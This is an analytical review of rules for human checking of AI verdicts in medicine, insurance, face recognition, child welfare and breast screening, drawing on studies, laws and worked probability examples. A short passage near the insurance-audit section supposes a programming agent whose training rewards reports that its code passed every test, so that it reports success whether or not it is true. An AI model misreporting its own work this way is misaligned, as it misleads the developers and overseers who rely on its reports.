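Suppose two equally qualified physicians see the same evidence and reach different diagnoses. Kempt and Nagel argue that each should become less confident, and that the physician in charge must justify whatever she decides. She can do so by exchanging reasons with her colleague, but not with an AI. Kempt and Nagel doubt that explanation tools will change this, because a physician interprets the tools' output using her own assumptions. So if an AI's diagnosis differs from hers, she can neither dismiss it nor argue with the AI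 about it.

They compare her to a physician whose colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before the two can discuss it. She can't simply adopt his diagnosis, however good his record was, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

Their *rule of disagreement* therefore requires another physician's opinion whenever the AI contradicts the first physician, but requires nothing further if the AI confirms her diagnosis. Without a disagreement, they write, physicians have "no reason to assume they could be mistaken", whether or not the diagnosis is correct. This claim is about when a physician is justified, so it isn't refuted just because the physician and the AI sometimes make the same mistake.

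Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the AI's speed, because the physician must make her own diagnosis first. They would relax the rule where no doctor is available.

They also say that the AI should agree with sufficiently high confidence, a condition the rule itself leaves out. This could make a large difference. In Maron and colleagues' experiment, the AI's confidence was much lower on errors it shared with the dermatologists, so a rule that closed only confident agreements would have reopened many of those cases.

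### Whether agreement needs reasons too

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) reply that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A physician who asks for a second opinion already has to explain why she was unsure and why she chose that colleague. If the colleague agrees, she still needs to know why, because two people can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence. With an opaque AI, she can't learn the reasons for its verdict, whether it agrees with her or not.

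The story of the dead colleague illustrates their point. If he had agreed with the other physician before he died, Kempt and Nagel would presumably let the diagnosis stand, even though the two physicians would have exchanged no more reasons than in the original story.

Jongsma and Sand conclude that if physicians must consult another physician when they disagree with an AI, they should also have to when they agree with it. They concede that this would eliminate the expected efficiency gains and make diagnosis slower than it is now, which they see as a possible reason to reject the rule. They prefer making AI easier to interpret and training physicians to monitor its accuracy and data quality. They also accept that opacity matters less in simple visual tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer.

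The effect on physicians' time depends on what the hospital does now. In the earlier example, the reviewer is right on 85% of cases and the AI on 90%, with independent errors, so they disagree on 22 cases in 100. A second physician would review those 22 under Kempt and Nagel's rule, and all 100 under Jongsma and Sand's extension. Per 100 cases, Kempt and Nagel's rule would save 78 readings in a breast screening programme where two radiologists already read every mammogram, but add 22 in a clinic where one physician decides alone.

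### How common shared errors would have to be

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the debate depends on how common false confirmations are and how much harm they do. In his thesis, Rosenbacke points out that false confirmations made up a large share of the errors in his own study, but that is the wrong figure for judging the rule, because if second physicians settled every dispute correctly, false confirmations would be all the remaining errors, however rare they were.

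Whether to recheck cases where the physician and the AI agree depends on how often those agreements are wrong and how accurate the recheck is, since rechecking will sometimes overturn a correct diagnosis. Suppose a second physician judges every agreed case from scratch, and a third decides if the second dissents. Each is right 85% of the time, independently of everyone else. They correct a wrong agreement only if both are right, which happens 72% of the time, and they overturn a correct agreement only if both are wrong, which happens 2.25% of the time. These effects balance when 3% of agreements are wrong. Below that, rechecking adds more errors than it removes.

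In the earlier example, 1.9% of agreements were wrong when errors were independent, and 6.9% when they were correlated. Meeting Jongsma and Sand's demand would slightly reduce accuracy in the first case. It could improve accuracy in the second if the extra physicians didn't tend to make the same mistakes.

In practice, the share of agreements that are wrong can be much higher. In the melanoma experiment with 109 physicians, 150 of 1,003 agreements were wrong, or 15%, according to counts from Wies and colleagues. Rechecking them would still do more harm than good, even though the 15% seems to favour Jongsma and Sand. These physicians were right on only 66% of the images when they worked alone. If two more physicians of that standard did the rechecking, it would help only if more than 21% of agreements were wrong.

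The same physicians looked again at the images on which they and the AI had agreed, with the AI's answer in view, and their answers became less accurate. A rule that closed every case of agreement would have given them 39 more correct answers.

Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement can hide many errors, but another opinion of the same quality may not help. Rosenbacke proposes basing the use of AI second opinions on the risk to patients and the AI's accuracy. The accuracy of any follow-up check matters just as much.

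### When there are more than two answers

Jongsma and Sand returned to the subject in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026). The paper's main example is a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

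A second physician may not resolve the disagreement, because treatment is urgent and she might recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots. The disagreement may also be useful. The first physician has spoken to the patient, who is worried about bleeding, while the AI has compared the case with many similar ones. The first physician might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had suggested. Other disagreements might call for repeating a test, adjusting a dose or referring the patient to a different specialist. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern every type of disagreement.

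That argument is persuasive for treatment decisions, which depend partly on what the patient values, but less so for a question such as whether a mole is cancerous, where a biopsy can show who was right.

Pozzi and colleagues also object that the rule treats the AI as a "confirmation machine". They argue that someone who doesn't know whether the human or the AI is right has no justification for treating agreement and disagreement differently. This goes too far, because we can know that disputed cases are riskier without knowing who is right in any of them.

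### The hybrid confirmation tree

None of the ethicists tested how accurate a disagreement rule would be. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of a version in which a human and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second human breaks the tie. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, by contrast, the first physician sees the AI's diagnosis, discusses the case with her colleague and makes the final decision.

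Suppose each human is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent. The tree can then reach the right answer in three ways.

| First human | AI | Tiebreaker | Probability | With *h* = 85%, *a* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | *h* × *a* | 76.5% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* | 7.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h* | 11.5% |

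In total, 95.2% of verdicts are correct, more than the human or the AI achieves alone. The tiebreaker votes in 22% of cases, so the average case takes 1.22 people. A vote among three such humans, with the third voting only if the first two differ, would be right 93.9% of the time and take an average of 2.26 people.

The verdict is still wrong in 4.8% of all cases. In 3.3%, the first human and the AI disagree and the tiebreaker gets it wrong, and in 1.5%, the first human makes the same error as the AI. A better tiebreaker could reduce the 3.3% but not the 1.5%.

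For yes-or-no questions, the tree means that the AI's answer stands unless two people independently reject it. Berger and colleagues correctly emphasise that at least one human approves every final decision, but no human can overrule the AI alone.

The tree therefore rarely overturns a correct AI answer, since both humans would have to be wrong. In the example, this happens to only 2.25% of correct answers. Correcting an AI error requires both humans to be right, so the tree corrects 72% of errors, while one person judging alone would get 85% of the same cases right.

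It also means that a sufficiently accurate AI does better without the tree. With humans who are right 85% of the time, the tree improves on the AI only when the AI's accuracy is below about 97%. Above that, the humans overturn more correct answers than wrong ones.

A hospital can adjust the balance between misses and false alarms by changing how readily the AI flags a case. If the AI flags everything, two people must call a case normal to clear it. If it flags nothing, two people must see a problem before anyone acts. Settings in between give the hospital more choice than a vote among humans does.

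### What correlated judgments do to the tree

The 95.2% figure holds only if the tiebreaker is still right 85% of the time on disputed cases. But a case that misled the first human may well mislead the next one.

Berger and colleagues model this by letting the AI and the tiebreaker each copy the first human's answer some of the time and judge independently otherwise. They measure the resulting similarity with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict from their accuracy and 1 when they always agree. The table applies their formula to the same example, with a kappa of 0 or about 0.4. (For the human and the AI, 0.4 corresponds to the earlier example in which they shared 6 errors per 100 cases.)

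| Similar judgments | Tree's accuracy | Cases needing a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 22% |
| Human and AI | 92.1% | 13% |
| The two humans | 91.1% | 22% |
| Both pairs | 89.2% | 13% |

In the last row, the tree is slightly less accurate than the AI alone. The human and the AI now share 6 errors per 100 cases, and the tree catches none of them. The tiebreaker is also much less useful. She is right 91% of the time when the first human was right, but only 51% of the time when the first human was wrong, which is the case in 9 of the 13 disputes.

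When Berger and colleagues simulated the tree with real judgments from six datasets, the AI alone was again more accurate than the tree in all six. The datasets covered skin cancer, faked videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The AI was more accurate than the tree even for rearrest, where it was only slightly better than the average person. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than votes among 15 people.

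In five of the six datasets, people's judgments were more like one another's than like the AI's. This helps explain why replacing one human voter with an AI was such an improvement. It also explains why a second human added less than the independent formula predicts.

An organisation that cares only about accuracy would therefore have done better to let the AI decide in these six tasks. The tree makes sense only if the organisation wants a person to approve each decision, for legal or ethical reasons, and the AI is not good enough to trust alone.

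### The tree compared with showing people the AI's advice

Most organisations that want a person to approve each decision show that person the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice*, by four of the same researchers, compares this with the tree, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, examining growths found in colonoscopies, and spotting fake hotel reviews. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with the judgments of every possible pair of people who had assessed it without help, then compared the accuracy of the result with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

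The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The advantage ranged from 0.2 points for judging whether beer reviews were positive to 6.6 for detecting fake hotel reviews. In four of the datasets, the interval for the difference included zero.

The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its overall advantage once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. That threshold would be higher if following a wrong AI did more harm than ignoring a right one.

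The difference comes from how people settle disputes, which arose in about a third of cases.

| Dispute | Share of all cases | Right answer after AI advice | Right answer from tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend and agreed with the AI far more often. This helped when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker did slightly worse than chance, presumably because many of those cases misled people too.

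Across both kinds of dispute, the tiebreaker was right about 62% of the time and people with advice about 52%. The AI was also right in about 62% of disputes, so calling in a second person was, on average, about as accurate as always accepting the AI's answer. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the tree did beat the AI in some datasets. Still, it suggests that much of the tree's advantage came from giving the AI's answers more weight, rather than from the second person's skill at spotting the AI's mistakes.

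This also limits what we can conclude from the result about confirming verdicts. The researchers' theoretical model assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. People sometimes do, as the melanoma experiment showed, and the overall comparison includes those changes. But the tree never corrects an error that the person and the AI share. In the melanoma data, one of the ten datasets, such errors made up a tenth of first judgments, so even a perfect tiebreaker couldn't have raised the tree's accuracy there above about 90%.

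### Judging the advice and taking enough of it

People given advice may do badly because they can't tell good advice from bad, or because they are too reluctant to take any. *Beyond AI advice* separates these two causes with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise.

The method uses two rates, both from cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The *hit rate* is how often people accept correct advice, and the *false alarm rate* is how often they accept wrong advice. In the pooled data, these were 34% and 20%. The formulas use *z*, which converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve:

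- *Discrimination* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate). Zero means that people can't tell good advice from bad.
- *Response bias* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]. A positive value means that people tend to reject advice, and a negative one that they tend to accept it.

The pooled rates give a low discrimination between correct and wrong advice, about 0.43, and a response bias of about 0.63 towards rejecting advice. With the same discrimination but no bias, people would accept 59% of correct advice and 41% of wrong advice, and so settle 59% of disputes correctly instead of 52%. Accepting advice more often would therefore have closed much of the gap with the tree, even if people had become no better at telling correct advice from wrong.

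Which problem matters more depends on the task. For hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the AI was right 87% of the time. People could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's bias was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have helped.

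Explanations didn't reliably improve either one. The tree was more accurate than 11 of the 16 versions of explained advice that the researchers examined from four of the datasets. It was less accurate than three, all involving hotel reviews, where the tiebreaker's accuracy was close to chance. In the melanoma experiment, explanations were no more accurate than plain advice, while the tree was about 3 points more accurate.

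The tree is less demanding for people, because they only need to be good at the task and never have to judge the AI. But the tiebreaker does need to be good at the task. In the five datasets where the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, the researchers divided those people into low, middle and high performers. With a low-performing tiebreaker, the tree was 1 to 3 points less accurate than advice. With a high-performing tiebreaker, it was more accurate than advice, by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for high performers. The researchers suggest saving senior doctors for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases.

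Many cases can still need a tiebreaker. The share was 20% for expert colonoscopists and 49% for hotel reviews. Tiebreakers would add substantial cost for a clinic that now uses one doctor with AI advice.

### Past judgments and real tiebreakers

Both papers recombine judgments that people had already made, so neither is a field trial. The people who served as tiebreakers didn't know they were settling a dispute. A real tiebreaker would probably know, and might take more care. If she also learned what the first reader and the AI had concluded, her judgment would no longer be independent.

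Some of the AI systems are also old, and the scoring doesn't always fit how a hospital or newsroom would use the tree. In a dataset on political headlines, ChatGPT 3.5 answered "unsure" for 65% of the true ones, which the researchers counted as wrong. In practice, an AI that gives no answer neither confirms nor contradicts anyone, so the case could go straight to a second person.

The first reader might change too, taking less care if she knows that an AI is judging the same case and that a colleague will settle any dispute. Suppose her accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, while the AI stays at 90% and the tiebreaker at 85%. If her extra errors are unrelated to the AI's, the tree's accuracy drops only from 95.2% to 94.1%, because the tiebreaker corrects most of them. If her extra errors all fall on cases that the AI also gets wrong, accuracy drops to 91%, because those cases never reach the tiebreaker.

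## Rules that set the check by what the verdict says

A disagreement rule needs a person to judge every case, because otherwise there is no human judgment to compare with the AI's. A *direction rule* sets the amount of review by the AI's verdict alone, which can save much more work. For example, an insurer might let software approve a request for an operation in seconds but have a doctor study the request before refusing it. American states, the European Union, a county child welfare office and a Swedish screening trial have all adopted direction rules, but they differ on which verdict gets closer review.

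### Insurance denials

Many American health insurers require a doctor to get their approval before giving a treatment, which is called *prior authorization*. More than a dozen states now have rules on how insurers may use AI in coverage decisions, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Four of these laws show how much the wording varies.

| Law | Applies from | Limit on AI | Automated approval |
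|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Not expressly permitted |
| Texas SB 815 | January 2026 | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Not mentioned |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | May not be the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care | Expressly permitted |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 2026 | May not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | AI may do the initial review |

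The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) is the clearest example of a rule that sets the check by what the verdict says. Insurers may use algorithms to "process and approve" requests, but only a licensed professional may deny one on grounds of medical necessity, and must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

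California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) reproduces, is less clear about approvals. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which seems to include a finding that care is necessary. But that sentence refers to a provision that restricts only denials and modifications, so an insurer could reasonably conclude that software may approve care.

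The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems* is stricter about denials. It defines automated systems to include those that only suggest or recommend a decision, so a doctor in Texas apparently can't base a denial even partly on an AI's recommendation, while a doctor in Washington can.

KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reports that President Trump issued an executive order against "excessive State regulation" of AI in December 2025. Seven states still passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), Washington's law took effect in June 2026, Iowa's on 1 July and Alabama's on 1 October. Colorado's, Georgia's and Utah's laws start in January 2027, and Illinois's starts in 2028.

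Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, argued that only physicians should deny care "because they've taken an oath to do no harm", according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's law, pointed to figures showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, or under 100,000, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Those figures cover claims for payment, not requests for prior authorization, but they suggest that few wrong denials are found unless somebody looks for them.

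### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) concerns remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of people. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The article requires no such check when the system finds no match.

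The Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match and adds that one of the two people may be the system's operator. The word "separately" suggests that each should reach a view alone, but the article doesn't expressly forbid the second person from learning what the first decided.

Requiring two confirmations protects people from false matches but also loses some true ones. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and rightly confirms 90% of true ones, and their errors are independent. Both will confirm only 4% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. If both checkers tend to mistake the same lookalikes for true matches, more than 4% of the false matches will get through.

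The rule isn't due to apply until 2 December 2027. The EU had planned to start it on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted that summer delayed it (Council of the European Union, 2026). The article also lets EU or national law waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. A false match can do some of its worst damage in those areas, since it may lead to an arrest.

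### A default investigation in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Like the tool in Douglas County, it gives a score from 1 to 20. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that, before the tool, staff dismissed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Those percentages don't prove that the staff were wrong, because a report about a high-risk family can be groundless.

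A high enough score makes "investigate" the default decision. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), who observed and interviewed the staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe 18 as the score at which a supervisor must go through an override process to dismiss a report. Low scores can also set a default. According to the county human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the default is to dismiss the report if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

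The override makes dismissing a high score more work than accepting it. A supervisor who agrees with the score doesn't have to justify anything further, and the family is investigated. The investigation is itself a check on whether the child is in danger, but the parents have to go through it.

The county's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) covers a later version of the tool. For one main type of report, investigations rose substantially among children with the high-risk default. The share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. This might mean the default added unnecessary investigations. But the county changed other policies at the same time, and the share also fell for another type of report, so the default may not have caused the drop.

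Overrides probably do some good. Kawakami and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that found the county's staff collectively used their discretion to compensate for mistaken scores.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested lighter review of mammograms that an AI scored as low risk, in a study of more than 100,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms with low risk scores and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

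The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that were found before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The workload figure comes from earlier results reported in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), and the numbers of cancers found follow from the published rates.

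| | AI group | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' readings | 44% fewer | |
| Cancers found at screening | About 340 | About 260 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

If the whole saving came from dropping second readings, about 88% of scans in the AI group had only one reader. Screening in that group still found 29% more cancers and raised no more false alarms.

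Interval cancers are the better test of what lighter review might miss, because they are found however many radiologists read the scan. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI group passed. An 18% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer per 3,000 women.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening is less decisive than it looks. Screening found about 80 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with no drop in interval cancers, the share would have risen to about 78%, because every extra cancer found at screening raises it. Some of the extra cancers might have stayed unnoticed until the next round, and some might never have caused harm.

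MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can have one radiologist instead of two read most women's scans if the AI also marks suspicious findings. It can't show how much the marks contributed, because the AI group got both the marks and the lighter review. Single reading may have missed some cancers with low scores while the marks helped radiologists find others. A trial that gave everyone the marks and varied only the number of readers could separate the two effects. The result also doesn't justify leaving low-scored scans unread by a radiologist, since a radiologist read every scan in the trial.

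### Whom the extra check protects

Lawmakers usually defend direction rules as protection for the person an adverse verdict would harm. Another reason for such rules is to catch serious problems that a reassuring verdict missed. These two reasons sometimes support checking the same verdict, but often they don't.

| Decision | Verdict that can harm the person directly | Verdict that can hide a costly miss | Extra step required |
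|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for treatment | Denial | Denial, if the patient needs the treatment | Clinician decides on denials |
| Identifying a face | Match | No match | Two people confirm a match |
| Investigating a family | High score | Low score | Supervisor must override to dismiss a high score |
| Screening for breast cancer | High score, which can lead to needless tests | Low score | Second radiologist reads high-scored scans |

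Deciding which verdicts to check is easy in health insurance, because a wrong denial harms the patient by leaving an illness untreated. This may be partly why so many states have adopted similar rules.

Child welfare is much harder, because a lawyer for the parents would want a second person to approve every investigation after a high score, while an advocate for the child would want one to approve every dismissal after a low score. Doing both would save the county little work. The county has mostly chosen to guard against dismissing children at high risk. Its age limit on the low-score default also makes sense if a missed danger is worse for a young child.

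In breast screening, MASAI had the second reader look at the scans that the AI scored high. A missed cancer is far worse than a needless test, which might seem a reason to check the low-scored scans instead. But an AI that works reasonably well gives high scores to most of the scans with cancer, so a second reader will usually find more cancers that the first reader overlooked among the high-scored scans.

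### Checking the reports that benefit whoever makes them

Economists have another argument for unequal checking, based on the risk of dishonesty. In 1979 Robert Townsend analysed a deal between a borrower who knows how much his business has earned and a lender who can find out only by paying for an inspection. The borrower may gain by claiming to have earned less than he did, but not by claiming more. The lender can therefore accept full repayment without an inspection and inspect only when the borrower says he can't pay. Economists call this problem *costly state verification*.

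In 1987, Kim Border and Joel Sobel extended the argument to random inspections. In their model, an authority takes payments from people whose wealth it can't see. Its best plan is to inspect people less often the more wealth they report.

The same reasoning applies to an insurer. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests for a $10,000 treatment and knows that 850 of the patients need it. A regulator can audit any decision, and its audits are always correct. If an audit finds that the insurer wrongly denied a request, the insurer must cover the treatment and pay a $40,000 fine.

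A false denial saves the insurer $10,000. If the regulator audits a share *q* of denials, a false denial also costs the insurer *q* × $50,000 on average. Cheating therefore stops paying when

*q* = gain ÷ (gain + fine) = 10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20%.

An honest insurer would deny 150 requests, so the regulator needs about 30 audits. If the regulator spread them over all 1,000 decisions, each denial would have only a 3% chance of an audit. A false denial would then cost the insurer $1,500 on average and save it $10,000. The regulator doesn't need to audit approvals to keep the insurer honest, because the insurer loses money on a false approval.

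The regulator can audit a verdict less often when the insurer gains less from it. If the insurer approves a $6,000 alternative for a patient who needs the $10,000 treatment, it saves $4,000, and auditing 9% of such decisions is enough to deter this. Less reliable audits have to be more frequent. If an audit catches a false denial only half the time, the regulator must audit 40% of denials instead of 20%.

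If the plan works, the 30 audits find nothing. A regulator who judged the audits by the errors they found would think them useless and might stop doing them, and then false denials would again be worth making. Audit supervisors make a similar mistake when they mark staff down for investigations that find nothing.

The fact that an AI can be wrong isn't enough to make this argument apply. A program that overlooks a tumour isn't lying and gains nothing from the all-clear, and the threat of a fine wouldn't make it more accurate. For mistakes like this, the earlier calculation of what a check is worth applies instead.

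The argument does apply to the insurer that uses the AI. The insurer chooses the software and can set it to approve only the clearest requests, so that most doubtful ones are denied. No single verdict would be a lie, but the insurer would profit from the denials overall. The argument is harder to apply to Allegheny County, because neither verdict clearly benefits the county. Dismissing a report saves it work, while investigating protects it from blame if the child later comes to harm.

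An AI could itself fit the model if its developer trained it with rewards that depend on what it reports. For example, if a developer rewarded a programming agent whenever it reported that its code passed every test, training would favour reports of success whether or not they were true, so the developer should check those reports most. The training would also have to include the penalty for a false report.

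### Getting round a known rule

Insurers may learn which verdicts trigger a review and find other ways to save money. If a denial requires a doctor, an insurer could keep asking for more documents or approve something cheaper. Several laws address these tactics. California's and Washington's cover delays and modifications as well as denials. Washington also sets deadlines of a few days and lets patients appeal when an insurer authorises a less intensive service than the doctor requested. Illinois has acted against *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed for.

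Random audits are harder to evade. In the example, the regulator audits 20% of denials. The insurer must know about the audits to be deterred by them, but knowing the rate doesn't let it profit from a false denial, because it doesn't know which denials the regulator will choose.

It is harder to make sure that the doctor who issues a denial has really examined the case. If software approves the straightforward requests and sends her the rest, she knows that it approved none of the requests she sees, even if it makes no recommendation. She may come to expect that most of them deserve denial. A law like Texas's can formally keep the AI's advice out of her decision, but she may still infer what that advice would have been.

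She may also have little reason to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much effort to put into verifying an AI's output. Her benefit from verifying depends on how often the AI is wrong, how likely she is to notice, and what a correct result is worth to her. With the paper's illustrative values, a worker of moderate speed and skill stops checking altogether once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. At 95%, her employer would still want her to put in three-quarters of the maximum effort.

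The employer in that example wants errors found, because it loses more from them than the worker does. An insurer that saves money on wrong denials may not want them found. Washington requires insurers to tell patients the credentials and specialty of the professional who oversaw a denial. Insurers must also report what percentage of denials were made with the help of AI, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Neither requirement would reveal how long the professional spent on the case.

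### The verdict that nobody checks

A direction rule can also leave the other verdict unchecked. Insurers have a reason to look for wrong approvals because they pay for them. But providers earn money from approved treatments, and if they learn which phrases lead to automatic approval, they can put them in every request. By the logic of costly state verification, the insurer should check the providers' claims that care is necessary, and the regulator should check the insurer's claims that it isn't. But neither the insurer's interest in saving money nor a rule about denials fully protects a patient from an operation she doesn't need.

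The danger is greater when nobody loses money by accepting the verdict unchecked. If Allegheny County dismisses a report after a low score, no investigator visits the family, and a mistake may stay hidden until someone makes another report. In MASAI, interval cancers revealed some of what screening missed, but child welfare has no equally dependable signal. The county could investigate a small random sample of the reports it would otherwise dismiss, though this would put some families through an investigation mainly to measure the tool's errors.

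Insurers can check a sample of approvals without troubling patients, since a doctor can reread the files. Washington already requires insurers to review their AI's performance and outcomes periodically. Those reviews could include approvals, but the law doesn't require insurers to check any.

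## Review designs that keep people checking expected verdicts

A law that requires a doctor to decide every denial doesn't ensure that she reads the file. Some researchers have therefore tried changing how reviewers work, for example by delaying or hiding the AI's verdict. Their tests mostly measured accuracy or agreement with the AI, and few recorded what reviewers expected before they saw its output.

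### Judging before the AI's answer appears

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the X-ray from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or more.

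The radiologists who judged first were less influenced by the flags. They reported 65% of the flagged findings, compared with 71% for the others. The difference is clearest near the 60% threshold, where the AI was about equally confident in the findings but flagged only those above the threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who judged first.

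Judging first didn't improve accuracy (90%, compared with 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone). On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the group that judged first did slightly better than the others when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

When radiologists judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, their judgment stays independent, as the hybrid confirmation tree requires, but they have no reason to reopen the case if the AI agrees. The eight radiologists who judged first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. The AI had contradicted 65 of those 70, and the other 5 were among the more than 9,000 answers it confirmed.

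They had plenty of shared errors to find. If the radiologists were right on 90% of findings and the AI on 94%, and their answers matched on 89%, both must have been wrong on about 2.5%, or roughly 260 answers. Even if all five changes were corrections, the radiologists fixed only about 2% of the errors they shared with the AI. (Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion, because the correct answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, and the researchers deliberately chose images that had divided them.)

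The radiologists could also say whether they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. Those who saw the AI's results from the start wanted one for 11% of the findings they reported without an AI flag, but for only 1% of those they reported with one. For those who judged first, the figures were 6% and 3%, so their caution depended less on whether the AI agreed. These rates are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Those who judged first may also have made this choice before seeing the AI's results and left it unchanged. If so, a hospital could make it a rule that, before seeing the AI's verdict, radiologists decide which scans need a second opinion, and that they can't cancel the request because the AI agrees.

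Radiologists might resist working this way. Those who judged first found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others.

### Evidence without a verdict

Another approach is to hide the AI's verdict and show only the evidence it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), with people who checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgment with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of its output. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

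| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and judgments | 86% | Significantly worse than without AI |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without AI |

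People who saw the AI's judgments and reasoning did best when the AI was right, but were misled when it was wrong. Search results with quotes helped when the AI was right and didn't seem to hurt when it was wrong. Search results alone made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the quotes.

The finding that quotes did no harm is less certain because the accuracy figures that Jain and colleagues report for people without AI are inconsistent. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the separate figures for sentences it got right and sentences it got wrong imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, but the reported overall figure is 69.3%. If that figure and the 71.3% for sentences the AI got right are both correct, people without AI were right about 66% of the time when the AI was wrong. The quotes would then have made people slightly less accurate on those sentences.

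The AI can still confirm what someone believes when its verdict is hidden, because it chooses the quotes. A person who already thinks a sentence is true may stop looking once she reads a quote that supports it. The researchers didn't record what people believed before seeing the AI's output, so the experiment can't show whether quotes that matched those beliefs made people check less.

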